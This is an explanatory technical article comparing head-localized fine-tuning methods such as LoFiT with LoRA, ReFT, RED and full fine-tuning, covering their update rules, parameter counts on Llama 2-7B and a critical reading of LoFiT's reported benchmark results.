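# Head-localized fine-tuning compared with LoRA, ReFT and full fine-tuning

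## What each method changes and how many parameters it trains

Head-localized fine-tuning adapts a language model to a task by changing only a small number of its attention heads, the parallel units that carry information from one word to another. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on examples of the task. In full fine-tuning, every weight in the model may change. Llama 2-7B, a 2023 Meta model used in many of the comparisons, has about 6.7 billion weights. Parameter-efficient methods freeze all or nearly all of the weights and train a much smaller set of numbers instead.

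LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds trainable low-rank corrections to some of the model's weight matrices. Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) leaves the matrices unchanged and trains edits to the intermediate vectors the model computes. Head-localized methods usually edit vectors too, but only at a few dozen selected attention heads, often by adding a fixed vector to each head's output.

Head-localized fine-tuning came out of interpretability research. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) made a model's answers more truthful by shifting the outputs of 48 heads in fixed directions. It computed these directions from the model's activations, without any fine-tuning. *LOFIT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) also shifts head outputs by fixed vectors, but learns the vectors from training examples. Researchers disagree about whether such a small change can replace LoRA or full fine-tuning,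 partly because they compare quite different things under the same name.

### From a head's output to the residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind these models, processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which in Llama 2-7B is 4,096 numbers wide. The model has 32 layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. Each block takes the residual stream as input and adds its output back in. Only the attention blocks pass information between tokens. The model divides each attention block into 32 heads, for a total of 1,024.

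A head uses a query matrix to turn the current token's vector into a query of 128 numbers. It uses a key matrix and a value matrix to produce a key and a value, also 128 numbers each, for that token and every earlier one. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The head's output, z, is the weighted average of the values.

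So z has 128 numbers while the residual stream has 4,096, and the output matrix W_O makes the translation. The layer stacks its 32 head outputs into one vector of 32 × 128 = 4,096 numbers and multiplies it by W_O, which is 4,096 by 4,096. Matrix multiplication is linear, so W_O splits into 32 blocks of 128 columns, one block per head:

W_O [z₁; z₂; …; z₃₂] = W_O⁽¹⁾z₁ + W_O⁽²⁾z₂ + … + W_O⁽³²⁾z₃₂

Every head therefore adds its own term to the residual stream. Li and colleagues describe attention this way, and *CASS* (2026), a paper on merging fine-tuned models, uses the same split to estimate how much each head contributes. Each head's term is limited to the subspace that its own block reaches, which has at most 128 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions.

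### The update rules

**Full fine-tuning** changes the pretrained weights from Φ₀ to Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ has as many entries as Φ₀ (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021, *LoRA*). Training repeatedly follows the gradient that raises the probability of each token in the target text. The other methods can use the same objective but differ in what they change.

**LoRA.** Take one frozen weight matrix W₀ that maps an input x to an output h. LoRA changes the computation to

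h = W₀x + BAx

where A squeezes x down to r numbers and B expands those r numbers back to full width. The rank r is small, typically single or double digits. A starts out random and B starts at zero, so at the first step the model behaves exactly as before. (There is also a fixed scaling factor, α/r, in front of BAx.) The user decides which matrices get this treatment. Hu and colleagues limited their own study to the attention matrices.

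**LoReFT.** This is the main variant of ReFT, and it acts on the residual-stream vector h itself:

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The r rows of R are directions in the residual stream, each of length one and at right angles to the others. Rh gives the current coordinates of h along those directions, and Wh + b gives the target coordinates. Rᵀ maps the difference back into the full 4,096 dimensions, leaving everything outside the r directions unchanged. *ReFT* (2024), the paper that introduced the method, applies the edit only at chosen layers and only to the first few and last few tokens of the prompt. DiReFT, a more efficient variant, drops the right-angle requirement and the subtraction, which gives h′ = h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b). This is close to LoRA applied to h instead of to a weight matrix.

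**RED.** Representation editing is simpler. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Parameter Efficiency in Fine-tuning via Representation Editing*, multiply each entry of a vector by a learned number and then add another learned number:

h′ = s ⊙ h + b

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. All the multipliers start at one and the additions at zero. Wu and colleagues applied the edit to the output of the feed-forward block in every layer. Yin and colleagues found that it worked better on the attention heads, so they applied it there for their comparison, using their own replication because the official code was not yet available. The version of RED that many readers know from head-tuning comparisons therefore edits every attention head.

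**Head scaling** multiplies a head's output z by learned values. With one multiplier per dimension, the rule is z′ = (1 + A) ⊙ z, where A holds 128 learned numbers for the head. With one multiplier per head, the rule is z′ = (1 + β)z, where β is a single learned number. Setting β = −1 switches the head off, and β = 1 doubles its output. *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting* (2026) uses one multiplier per head.

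**Head offset.** The learned vector v is the same for every input and every token:

z′ = z + v

Yin and colleagues' LoFiT ends up with this rule on its selected heads, adding v at every position, including each token the model generates. *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (Lai, Fraser and Titov, 2025) presents JoLA, which combines an offset and a scaling on each head. The offset and the scaling each have a learned gate that can turn them off.

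**A head's own weights.** One can train the parts of the four attention matrices that belong to the head instead of editing the output. These parts are the head's 128 rows in each of the query, key and value matrices and its 128 columns of W_O. *Targeted Adaptation of World-Action Models via Interaction and Motion Heads* (2026) describes HeadLight, a method for models that predict both video and a robot's actions. HeadLight adds a trainable update, starting at zero, to exactly these rows and columns.

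This edit is much more powerful than scaling because new query and key rows change which tokens the head attends to, and the softmax makes that change nonlinear. *CASS* notes that, in merged models, keeping or removing a head's weight update is not algebraically the same as multiplying the head's output by one or zero. No choice of A, β or v can redirect a head's attention to different tokens within its own layer.

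### Counting the numbers on Llama 2-7B

The counts follow from the matrix shapes. At rank 8, a LoRA correction to one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix trains A and B, which have 8 × 4,096 numbers each, or 65,536 together. Yin and colleagues applied it to the query and value matrices in all 32 layers, for a total of 4,194,304. A rank-8 LoReFT edit trains R and W, also 8 × 4,096 each, plus 8 numbers for b, or 65,544 per layer if the edited tokens share one edit. A head's own weights are four blocks of 128 × 4,096, or 2,097,152 numbers.

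| Method and setting | Calculation | Trained numbers | Share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | every weight | about 6.7 billion | 100% |
| Own weights of 32 heads | 32 × 4 × 128 × 4,096 | 67,108,864 | 1% |
| LoRA, rank 8, query and value matrices | 32 × 2 × 2 × 8 × 4,096 | 4,194,304 | 0.06% |
| LoReFT, rank 8, all layers | 32 × (2 × 8 × 4,096 + 8) | 2,097,408 | 0.03% |
| RED, all layers | 32 × 2 × 4,096 | 262,144 | 0.004% |
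| Head scaling per dimension, all heads | 1,024 × 128 | 131,072 | 0.002% |
| Head offsets, 96 heads | 96 × 128 | 12,288 | 0.0002% |
| Head offsets, 32 heads | 32 × 128 | 4,096 | 0.00006% |
| Head scaling, one number per head, all heads | 1,024 × 1 | 1,024 | 0.00002% |

Localized fine-tuning can still train many parameters. The 32 heads in the second row are only 3% of the model's heads, but tuning their weights trains 16 times as many parameters as the LoRA setting and more than 5,000 times as many as offsets on 96 heads. One head's weights contain about as many parameters as LoReFT trains across every layer, and two heads' weights contain as many as the LoRA setting trains. The HeadLight figure is of the same order, at 1.57 million parameters per head, which equals four blocks of 128 × 3,072 in a somewhat narrower model.

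LoRA spreads a rank-8 correction over all 32 heads in a layer, while head-weight training allows a correction of rank up to 128 in each of the trained head's blocks and leaves the other heads' weights unchanged. Head-weight training still allows much more freedom in total, and a result for one method is weak evidence about the other.

Parameter ratios against LoRA depend on the rank and the matrices chosen for it. *ReFT* reports that its methods use 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA, but in the table's settings LoReFT uses half as many. Wu and colleagues report that RED uses 32 times fewer than LoRA, which matches a rank-16 LoRA on two matrices per layer. With rank 8, the ratio is 16. Yin and colleagues report that LoFiT trains 20 to 200 times fewer parameters than its competitors. Their counts for Llama 2-7B give about 21 times fewer than RED, 171 times fewer than LoReFT and 341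 times fewer than LoRA, so the LoRA ratio is above their stated range.

The LoRA used by Lai and colleagues trains about 66 million parameters, roughly 16 times as many as the one used by Yin and colleagues. Lai and colleagues report its size as 0.826% of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. If a head method beats one of these LoRAs and loses to the other, the difference in LoRA size is among the first things to check.

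### What a head offset can express

Put an offset vᵢ on each selected head i in one layer and follow it through W_O. The attention block now adds the sum of W_O⁽ⁱ⁾(zᵢ + vᵢ) over the selected heads, plus the unchanged terms of the others. Multiply out, and this equals the original attention output plus

c = Σ W_O⁽ⁱ⁾vᵢ, summed over the selected heads

Because c does not depend on the text, the offsets of all the selected heads in one layer add up to a single constant vector of 4,096 numbers, however many heads the method selects. The layer adds this vector to the residual stream of every token. Li and colleagues derive this for their own intervention and use it to store the whole edit as a bias on the output matrix.

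Head offsets are therefore a restricted form of layer offset. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, study the unrestricted kind, usually called a steering vector, which has the form h′ = h + αv, where v can point in any direction in the residual stream. With k selected heads in a layer, c must lie in the subspace that those heads write to, which has at most 128k dimensions. Ninety-six heads spread evenly over 32 layers would give three per layer, so c could span at most 384 of the 4,096 dimensions. In practice, Yin and colleagues found that the selected heads are concentrated in a few neighbouring layers, and a layer with no selected heads gets no offset. If a method selects all 32 heads in a layer and W_O is invertible, c can be any vector.

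A head's attention weights sum to one, so adding v to the head's output is the same as adding v to the value vector of every token it reads. The offset therefore contributes the same vector whichever tokens the head attends to. Selecting a head for an offset fixes the subspace available to c and affects how training moves within that subspace. The gradient reaches vᵢ through W_O⁽ⁱ⁾, so equal-sized steps in vᵢ move c further along the directions in which the head writes strongly. The offset doesn't change how well the head does its own job, so a gain from tuning the offsets of certain heads is not by itself evidence that the task depends on what those heads compute.

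The other edits depend on the input. LoRA adds BAx, which changes with x. LoReFT changes h by an amount that depends on h. When W = R, its rule reduces to h + Rᵀb, so the constant offset is a special case of LoReFT. Head scaling also depends on the input, because A ⊙ z grows with the head's output z and is zero when z is zero, but its effect stays inside the 128-dimensional subspace that the head already wrote to.

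A constant offset can still affect inputs differently because the layers above it are not linear. For example, if a feed-forward unit turns on only when its input passes some level, the offset will turn it on for tokens that were already close to that level and do nothing for the rest. The offset can also change attention in later layers. If it shifts the current token's vector x and each earlier token's vector y by c, then, leaving aside normalization and position encoding, the attention score gains one term from x and c, one from c and y, and one from c alone. Only the term from c and y varies across the earlier tokens, so the softmax cancels the other two. The later head then favours certain earlier tokens more, and which ones it favours depends on the input text.

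When an offset is added in an early or middle layer, the many layers above it can turn the constant into something selective. An offset near the top has few layers above it, so it acts more like a fixed preference for certain words. Yin and colleagues translated trained offsets directly into vocabulary. After training on CLUTRR, a test of reasoning about family relations, the offset of one head in the last layer decoded to tokens such as "descend", "family", "brother" and "relatives". They report that only some offsets are readable in this way. The examples are hand-picked, but they are what one would expect from a constant added just before the output.

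### Trained, stored and selection-stage parameters

A reported count such as "12,288 parameters" covers only the final edit, and a method may train more parameters to produce it. LoFiT first trains scalings on all 1,024 heads (131,072 parameters), with a penalty that pushes them toward zero. It ranks the heads by the size of their scalings, keeps the top few percent, discards the scalings and trains offsets on the remaining heads. Both stages use the same training data. With 96 selected heads, the two stages train 143,360 parameters in total, or 55% of RED's count and 3.4% of the rank-8 LoRA's, which agrees with the "half" and "3%" that Yin and colleagues give in a footnote. LoFiT still trains fewer parameters than either method, but counting both stages reduces its advantage over RED from a factor of 21 to less than two.

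The earlier, untrained method also had a selection stage, in which Li and colleagues fit a small classifier to each head's output to see how well it separated true answers from false ones. At 128 weights per head, the classifiers again have 131,072 weights in total, but each one trains separately and no gradient has to pass through the language model.

JoLA selects heads while it trains, so a single count covers both training and selection. It trains a scaling and an offset on every head, plus the gates, and afterwards drops the edits whose gates have closed. On an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, which also has 1,024 heads of size 128, it trains at least 262,144 numbers, as many as RED. Lai and colleagues list 0.0002% for JoLA, about 16,000 numbers, which can only be the count for the edits that remain after training. They list LoFiT at 0.0002% in the appendix and 0.002% in the main text.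 Counting only the offsets on 128 heads would give the smaller figure, and adding the selection stage would give roughly the larger one, but they don't explain the difference, and it may be a mistake.

Once a method trains as few parameters as LoRA, training even fewer saves little memory. Full fine-tuning needs so much memory because the common optimizer Adam keeps two running averages for every trained parameter. Hu and colleagues cut the requirement for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes by switching to LoRA. But the rank-8 LoRA on Llama 2-7B needs only about 34 megabytes for those averages, compared with 13.5 gigabytes for the frozen model at 16-bit precision. Reducing the number of trained parameters further, to 12,288, saves almost no memory, and training still has to run the frozen model forward and send gradients back through it.

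Training fewer parameters does save storage. At 16-bit precision, a fully fine-tuned copy of Llama 2-7B takes 13.5 gigabytes, the LoRA about 8 megabytes and the offsets about 25 kilobytes. The difference matters to someone who keeps thousands of versions of a model. The other possible benefit of training so few parameters is that it leaves less room to memorize a small training set, but that has to be tested by experiment.

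The last practical difference is whether the edit can disappear into the weights after training, so that the adapted model runs at the speed of the original. Extra components can slow a model down even when they contain few parameters, because the hardware has to work through them in sequence. Hu and colleagues timed two designs that insert small trainable modules between a model's existing blocks, and found one pass through GPT-2 medium 21% to 30% slower when it handled a single short text. The methods compare as follows:

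- LoRA merges completely. One stores W₀ + BA in place of W₀, and can subtract BA again later.
- Updates to a head's own weights merge in the same way, as additions to the four matrices.
- Head scalings merge by multiplying the head's columns of W_O.
- Head offsets merge into a bias after W_O. Llama 2 has no such bias as released, so the merged model carries an extra 4,096 numbers for each layer with a selected head, up to 131,072 in all. This is more than the method trained, but the added computation is close to zero.
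- RED merges too. Its multipliers go into the matrix just before the edit (or just after it, if the edit sits on the heads), and its additions become a bias.
- LoReFT does not merge. Its edit applies to some tokens and not others, and it acts on the residual stream, where there is no weight matrix to absorb it.

LoReFT still adds only a modest amount of computation, because it edits a fixed number of prompt tokens, regardless of the prompt's length, and no generated tokens. Bao and colleagues explain that these edits influence the generated tokens mainly through the prompt's stored keys and values.

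Merging also blurs a common way of classifying these methods. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes methods that modify a model's weights from steering, which modifies its activations while it runs and is easy to undo. A head offset can be kept as a separate activation edit that one can switch off, or stored as a bias, which changes the weights but produces identical outputs. Hu and colleagues give one reason to keep edits separate even when they could be merged. Merging LoRA makes it awkward to serve requests for several tasks in one batch, since each task would need its own copy of the weights.

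## LoFiT on truthfulness and reasoning with a few hundred examples

A 25-kilobyte edit is useful only if the tuned model performs about as well as one tuned with LoRA. Yin and colleagues compared LoFiT with LoRA, RED and ReFT on seven tasks, using 100 to 350 training examples per task. They tuned Llama 2-7B, Llama 2-13B and Gemma-7B, a Google model from early 2024. They concluded that LoFiT performs comparably to LoRA with far fewer trained parameters. Their scores support this on the study's three main tasks, but less clearly on the other four.

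### The two training stages

LoFiT begins by training a scaling vector A on every head, with one number per dimension. The entries of A start as random numbers very close to zero (σ = 0.001), so the model is almost unchanged at first. Training minimizes

task loss + λ Σ|A|

where the sum runs over every entry for every head. The second term is an L1 penalty. It pulls each entry toward zero equally hard whatever the entry's size, so an entry stays large only if the task loss keeps pushing it outward. Yin and colleagues set λ between 0.0005 and 0.005. After training, they score each head by the norm (the length) of its vector A and keep the K heads with the highest scores.

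LoFiT then discards the scalings and trains an offset vector on each selected head, again starting near zero.

Yin and colleagues also tried a more direct way to choose heads, which was to train offsets on all of them and keep the heads with the largest offsets. The chosen heads gave an average accuracy of 69.9 across three tasks and three models, compared with 73.4 for heads chosen by scaling. They suggest that scalings overfit less because a scaling can only strengthen or weaken what a head already outputs. Another reason may be that an offset is added regardless of what the head computes, so only scalings push training towards heads whose computation matters for the task.

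The selection of heads is at least repeatable. Two runs on the same task with different random seeds produced sets of heads that overlapped by 88% to 97%.

The study selects either about 3% or about 10% of heads. At 3%, the number of heads selected, K, is 16 in Gemma-7B, 32 in Llama 2-7B and 48 in Llama 2-13B. At 10%, K is 48, 96 and 160, respectively. The study compares ways of choosing heads at 3% and compares LoFiT with LoRA at 10%.

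Smaller head budgets generally needed larger learning rates. On Llama 2-7B, the tuned rate for the offsets was 0.01 with 32 heads and 0.005 with 96. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), which also trained head edits on TruthfulQA, reports the same pattern on Alpaca-7B, with rates of 0.0001 for all heads, 0.0005 for 16 heads and 0.002 for a single head. Presumably each parameter has to change more when fewer are trained. Comparing head budgets at one fixed learning rate would therefore make small budgets look worse than they are.

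### Tasks and training objectives

TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often get wrong because of a common misconception. One asks what the red liquid from a cooked steak is (myoglobin, not blood). Yin and colleagues trained on 326 questions, used 82 for validation and tested on 407, with two-fold cross-validation. They report two multiple-choice scores:

- **MC1** is the share of questions on which the model gives its highest probability to the one correct answer, out of four or five.
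- **MC2** applies when several of the listed answers are true. It is the share of the model's probability that falls on the true ones.

MQuAKE tests whether a model can reason from a changed fact. Each prompt contains "Imagine that", followed by the changed fact and a question that takes two steps to answer from it. The dataset was split into 134 training, 95 validation and 864 test questions. In CLUTRR, the model reads a short story about a family and has to work out how two of the characters are related, again in two steps. It has 300 training, 450 validation and 450 test questions. Both tasks are scored by exact match.

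The other four tasks are standard benchmarks for parameter-efficient methods. SIQA has questions about social situations, ARC-Challenge (ARC-c) has science questions, and BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage. Each had 100 training examples. SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, had 350.

On every task except TruthfulQA, training simply raises the probability of the correct response. Earlier work had found this ineffective on TruthfulQA, so Yin and colleagues used direct preference optimization there, a method that trains on pairs of answers. For a truthful answer y⁺ and an untruthful answer y⁻ to the same question, the loss is

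−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) ] )

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ the probability under the original model, σ the logistic function and β a constant set to 0.5. The loss falls as the truthful answer gains probability relative to the untruthful one. MC1 measures nearly the same thing, so high multiple-choice scores after this training are not very surprising. LoRA and RED were trained with the same objective, which keeps the comparison between trained methods fair.

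### Results on the three main tasks

| Model | Method | TruthfulQA MC1 | TruthfulQA MC2 | MQuAKE | CLUTRR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | untuned | 28.4 | 43.4 | 18.9 | 64.7 | 38.8 |
| | LoFiT | 56.3 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 92.0 | 74.1 |
| | LoRA | 52.6 | 71.5 | 75.0 | 91.1 | 72.6 |
| | RED | 56.3 | 76.8 | 75.9 | 89.1 | 74.5 |
| | ReFT | 48.6 | 68.8 | 77.2 | 87.6 | 70.5 |
| Llama 2-13B | untuned | 29.1 | 44.3 | 25.4 | 64.7 | 40.9 |
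| | LoFiT | 57.0 | 76.8 | 76.3 | 92.2 | 75.6 |
| | LoRA | 56.3 | 75.4 | 76.4 | 92.2 | 75.1 |
| | RED | 53.7 | 74.1 | 76.4 | 93.8 | 74.5 |
| | ReFT | 53.2 | 72.9 | 75.4 | 93.6 | 73.8 |
| Gemma-7B | untuned | 31.5 | 48.1 | 23.3 | 60.2 | 40.8 |
| | LoFiT | 60.2 | 78.3 | 73.7 | 91.2 | 75.9 |
| | LoRA | 60.8 | 78.9 | 75.7 | 92.9 | 77.1 |
| | RED | 60.5 | 78.2 | 71.9 | 90.2 | 75.2 |
| | ReFT | 46.8 | 69.5 | 75.4 | 90.2 | 70.5 |

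LoFiT is ahead of LoRA by 1.5 points on Llama 2-7B and 0.5 on Llama 2-13B, and behind by 1.2 on Gemma-7B. The scores are averages over two random seeds. With test sets of this size, sampling alone gives a single accuracy a standard error of roughly 1.3 to 1.7 points. Yin and colleagues ran significance tests on the choice of heads but report none for the comparison with LoRA. The fairest reading is that the two methods are level. (ReFT has the lowest average on all three models, a ranking that other studies do not share.)

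The averages also count TruthfulQA twice, once for each of its scores. If each task counts once, LoFiT's lead on Llama 2-7B shrinks to about one point, and nearly all of it comes from TruthfulQA. LoRA's learning rate for that model and task was 0.0001, ten times lower than in its other eight settings on these tasks, and Llama 2-7B is also the only model on which LoRA clearly trails LoFiT on TruthfulQA. The validation set used to choose the rate had only 82 questions, so an accuracy near 50% could be off by five or six points through chance. An unlucky choice of learning rate could explain the whole lead, though the results don't prove that it did.

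LoFiT's advantage over untrained interventions is far larger. At the 3% budget on Llama 2-7B, LoFiT averages 74.3, compared with 46.4 for Inference-Time Intervention and 53.8 for Representation Engineering, which computes a direction from contrasting prompts and adds it at a chosen layer.

Most of LoFiT's advantage over Inference-Time Intervention comes from training the offsets. Inference-Time Intervention averages 45.4 on Llama 2-7B, with MC1 as the TruthfulQA score. When Yin and colleagues kept its head selection method but trained the offsets, the average rose to 72.5. Using LoFiT's own heads raised it to 73.7.

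Some of the gain on MQuAKE and CLUTRR may also come from learning the expected form of the answer. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for a correct answer in the wrong words, and the untuned models' prompts contained no examples. An offset can easily add a constant push toward short answers or family words. The study has no baseline with a few worked examples in the prompt, which would have shown how much of the gain came from learning the answer's form.

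### Open-ended answers

Choosing among listed answers is easier than writing a truthful one, so Yin and colleagues also had the Llama models write their own answers to the TruthfulQA test questions. GPT-4 judged each answer for truthfulness and informativeness. The overall score is the product of the two percentages, so a model that always answers "I have no comment" scores poorly even though it never says anything false.

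| Model | Method | Truthful | Informative | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | untuned | 35.7 | 92.7 | 33.1 |
| | LoFiT | 67.2 | 87.5 | 58.9 |
| | LoRA | 64.3 | 88.0 | 56.6 |
| | RED | 66.5 | 91.4 | 60.8 |
| Llama 2-13B | untuned | 38.6 | 93.9 | 36.3 |
| | LoFiT | 67.5 | 90.7 | 61.2 |
| | LoRA | 67.2 | 90.5 | 60.8 |
| | RED | 67.0 | 94.6 | 63.4 |

LoFiT again performs about as well as LoRA. RED has the highest product of truthfulness and informativeness on both models, because its answers stay more informative. All the tuned models are much more truthful than the untuned ones, but most lose a few points of informativeness.

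LoFiT's answers were much less informative in a later evaluation. *REAL* (2025), a paper on choosing which parts of a model to steer, tested LoFiT on the chat version of Llama 2-7B with gpt-5-mini as the judge. Truthfulness was 67.7%, almost the same as before, but informativeness was only 18.7%, for a product of 12.7. The cause is unclear because the model and the judge both differ from the earlier test. The tuned chat model may have become evasive, or the new judge may be stricter about what counts as informative. *REAL*'s own method, which keeps LoFiT's training but selects heads differently, reached only 28.5% informativeness under the same judge, so the problem is not confined to LoFiT's choice of heads. LoFiT's multiple-choice gains held up better, as *REAL* reports an MC1 of 59.6 on that chat model, compared with 28.5 without steering.

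### The commonsense and mathematics tasks

| Model | Method | SIQA | ARC-c | BoolQ | SVAMP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | untuned | 48.3 | 45.9 | 77.4 | 36.7 | 52.1 |
| | LoFiT | 59.3 | 50.3 | 80.9 | 52.3 | 60.7 |
| | LoRA | 59.8 | 50.6 | 80.8 | 56.7 | 62.0 |
| | RED | 60.4 | 51.5 | 82.2 | 55.3 | 62.4 |
| | RED, upper half of layers | 55.5 | 49.7 | 77.6 | 52.7 | 58.9 |
| | ReFT | 58.1 | 51.0 | 80.1 | 52.7 | 60.5 |
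| Llama 2-13B | untuned | 50.3 | 49.4 | 81.7 | 46.7 | 57.0 |
| | LoFiT | 63.4 | 65.4 | 85.4 | 62.3 | 69.1 |
| | LoRA | 66.4 | 67.6 | 84.1 | 63.7 | 70.4 |
| | RED | 65.3 | 64.2 | 82.5 | 63.0 | 68.7 |
| | RED, upper half of layers | 59.1 | 65.5 | 82.3 | 60.7 | 66.9 |
| | ReFT | 62.5 | 64.1 | 84.3 | 60.7 | 67.9 |

LoFiT trails LoRA by 1.3 points on both models. Yin and colleagues suggest that these tasks require recalling knowledge memorized in pretraining, and that training more parameters helps with this more than choosing good heads.

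The Llama 2-7B scores do not fit this explanation well. Nearly all of LoFiT's shortfall against LoRA comes from SVAMP, where LoFiT scores 52.3 and LoRA 56.7. On SIQA, ARC-c and BoolQ, LoFiT is within half a point of LoRA. SVAMP problems state the numbers they use and need little outside knowledge. The SVAMP gap is also about 13 of 300 test problems, so it is not very reliable.

The explanation fits the Llama 2-13B results better. LoFiT trails LoRA by 3.0 points on SIQA and 2.2 on ARC-c, both of which depend on what the model already knows. It leads by 1.3 points on BoolQ, where the prompt includes a passage to answer from. But TruthfulQA also depends on recalling facts, and LoFiT slightly outperforms LoRA on it with this model.

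The idea that more parameters help is also doubtful, at least as a matter of simple counting. On Llama 2-7B, RED averages slightly more than LoRA with a sixteenth of the trained numbers, and LoFiT averages slightly more than ReFT with far fewer still. LoFiT also beats the version of RED that edits only the upper half of the layers, although that version trains about ten times as many numbers as LoFiT's final offsets. (The two are closer in size if one includes LoFiT's discarded scalings.)

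How much of the computation a method edits might matter more than how many parameters it trains. RED and LoRA edit every layer at every token, and they have the two best SVAMP scores on both models. Of the other three methods, LoFiT edits only layers with selected heads, the reduced RED skips the lower layers, and ReFT edits only a few prompt tokens. With 300 test problems, this evidence is only suggestive. Giving LoFiT more heads on ARC-c and SVAMP would test directly whether the gap closes, but Yin and colleagues varied the number of heads only on MQuAKE and CLUTRR. Their released code covers only the three main tasks, so running this test would require rebuilding part of the setup.

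### Fewer examples and fewer heads

To see how much data each method needs, Yin and colleagues trained Llama 2-7B on CLUTRR and MQuAKE with different numbers of examples, using LoFiT to edit 10% of the attention heads. LoFiT scored higher than both LoRA and RED with 100 examples or fewer, and the three were comparable with about 300 to 1,000. Each score is an average of two runs.

This is the strongest evidence in the study that a very small edit has an advantage in accuracy as well as storage. The usual explanation would be that LoRA, unlike LoFiT, has enough trainable parameters to memorize a tiny training set. However, training length could produce the same pattern. Training runs for five epochs (passes through the data) on these tasks, with eight examples per update, so a hundred examples give about 65 updates and a thousand give 625. With the smallest training sets, LoRA may not have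 finished learning. The study lists one tuned learning rate per method for each model and task, with no separate rates for smaller training sets. Training all three methods for the same number of updates at every data size would distinguish between the two explanations.

The advantage also doesn't appear on SIQA, ARC-c and BoolQ, which had 100 training examples each. LoFiT roughly ties with LoRA on all three with the 7B model and loses to it on two of them with the 13B model. Lai and colleagues later retested LoFiT in a low-data setting and found that it performed well below LoRA. The learning curves show an advantage on two tasks with one model, which isn't enough to expect it on every small dataset.

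Accuracy on MQuAKE and CLUTRR rises with the number of selected heads up to about 10% to 20% of all heads, then flattens. Yin and colleagues think that below this level the offsets, which total fewer than 10,000 parameters, are too few to express what the task requires.

Their results at the two main budgets suggest that the point of saturation depends on the task:

| Model | Heads tuned | TruthfulQA MC1 | MQuAKE | CLUTRR |
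|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 32 | 58.1 | 73.4 | 89.7 |
| | 96 | 56.3 | 73.7 | 92.0 |
| Llama 2-13B | 48 | 56.7 | 76.2 | 89.7 |
| | 160 | 57.0 | 76.3 | 92.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 16 | 60.5 | 69.4 | 86.7 |
| | 48 | 60.2 | 73.7 | 91.2 |

Roughly tripling the number of heads adds between 2.3 and 4.5 points on CLUTRR. On MQuAKE it makes a difference only for Gemma-7B. It doesn't help on TruthfulQA, where the best score for Llama 2-7B comes from 32 heads, or 4,096 trained parameters. A very small edit seems to be enough to make these models prefer true answers over common misconceptions, while a somewhat larger one helps them work out family relations.

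Gains should flatten somewhat as more heads are selected, because the offsets in a layer add up to a single constant vector. Once a layer has enough selected heads to reach the useful directions, more heads there add little.

### How much the choice of heads matters

LoFiT is named for localization, the idea that a few particular heads matter for a task. To test this idea, Yin and colleagues kept the second stage and changed only how they chose heads. They compared LoFiT's heads with random heads, the heads with the largest trained offsets, and heads chosen by probes, the small classifiers that Inference-Time Intervention fits to each head's output. They also used probes to choose whole layers. The scores below are averages over the three models at the 3% budget.

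| Heads chosen by | TruthfulQA MC1 | MQuAKE | CLUTRR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling (LoFiT) | 58.4 | 73.0 | 88.7 | 73.4 |
| Probes on heads | 56.8 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |
| Size of trained offsets | 49.7 | 71.4 | 88.6 | 69.9 |
| Random choice | 52.0 | 68.1 | 88.2 | 69.4 |
| Probes on layers | 43.6 | 72.7 | 85.2 | 67.2 |

Training offsets on randomly chosen heads gives scores that are, on average, within four points of those from the heads LoFiT selects. The untuned models average about 38 on the same measures, so random heads give close to nine-tenths of LoFiT's improvement. The gap between random and selected heads is 6.4 points on TruthfulQA and 4.9 on MQuAKE, but only half a point on CLUTRR, where random heads do better than the selected ones on Llama 2-13B.

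The random control seems to have used only one random set of heads per model, since the paper's overlap figures give a similarity of exactly 1.00 between the random sets from its two runs. We therefore don't know how much scores vary from one random set to another. The study lists tuned learning rates for LoFiT's heads but none for the other selections, so the alternatives may have trained at unsuitable rates. Choosing layers by probes gave 31.5 on TruthfulQA with Llama 2-13B, barely above the untuned model's 29.1. This low score seems to reflect a failed training run more than how well a layer-wide offset can work.

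A second experiment swapped heads between tasks. When Yin and colleagues tuned Llama 2-7B for TruthfulQA using the heads selected for MQuAKE, MC1 fell from 58.1 to 45.8, about the same as with random heads (46.6). Heads selected for CLUTRR gave 47.1. On all three models, heads selected for other tasks did significantly worse on TruthfulQA than those selected for it. Swapping heads mostly made little difference on CLUTRR, and Yin and colleagues suggest that the task is easy enough to learn almost anywhere in the model.

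One result from the swap is hard to explain. On Gemma-7B, the heads selected for TruthfulQA and those selected for CLUTRR overlap by 62%, or about 10 heads out of 16. Yet tuning the CLUTRR heads for TruthfulQA gave 55.2, the same as tuning random heads, while tuning the TruthfulQA heads gave 60.5. Either the benefit comes from the few heads that differ, or something other than the choice of heads can produce differences of about five points.

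Other studies disagree about whether selecting heads helps. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) steered heads on reasoning problems with directions computed from activations, without training. It chose heads by how well those directions separated two kinds of example and found no consistent advantage over random heads, across several head counts and 512 test problems. *Efficient Few-Shot Continual Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned two selected heads in each block of a vision-language model and found that randomly chosen heads did clearly worse, failing to generalize well.

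The two findings may be compatible, because a head's existing function probably matters more when training changes its weights than when an edit only shifts its output.

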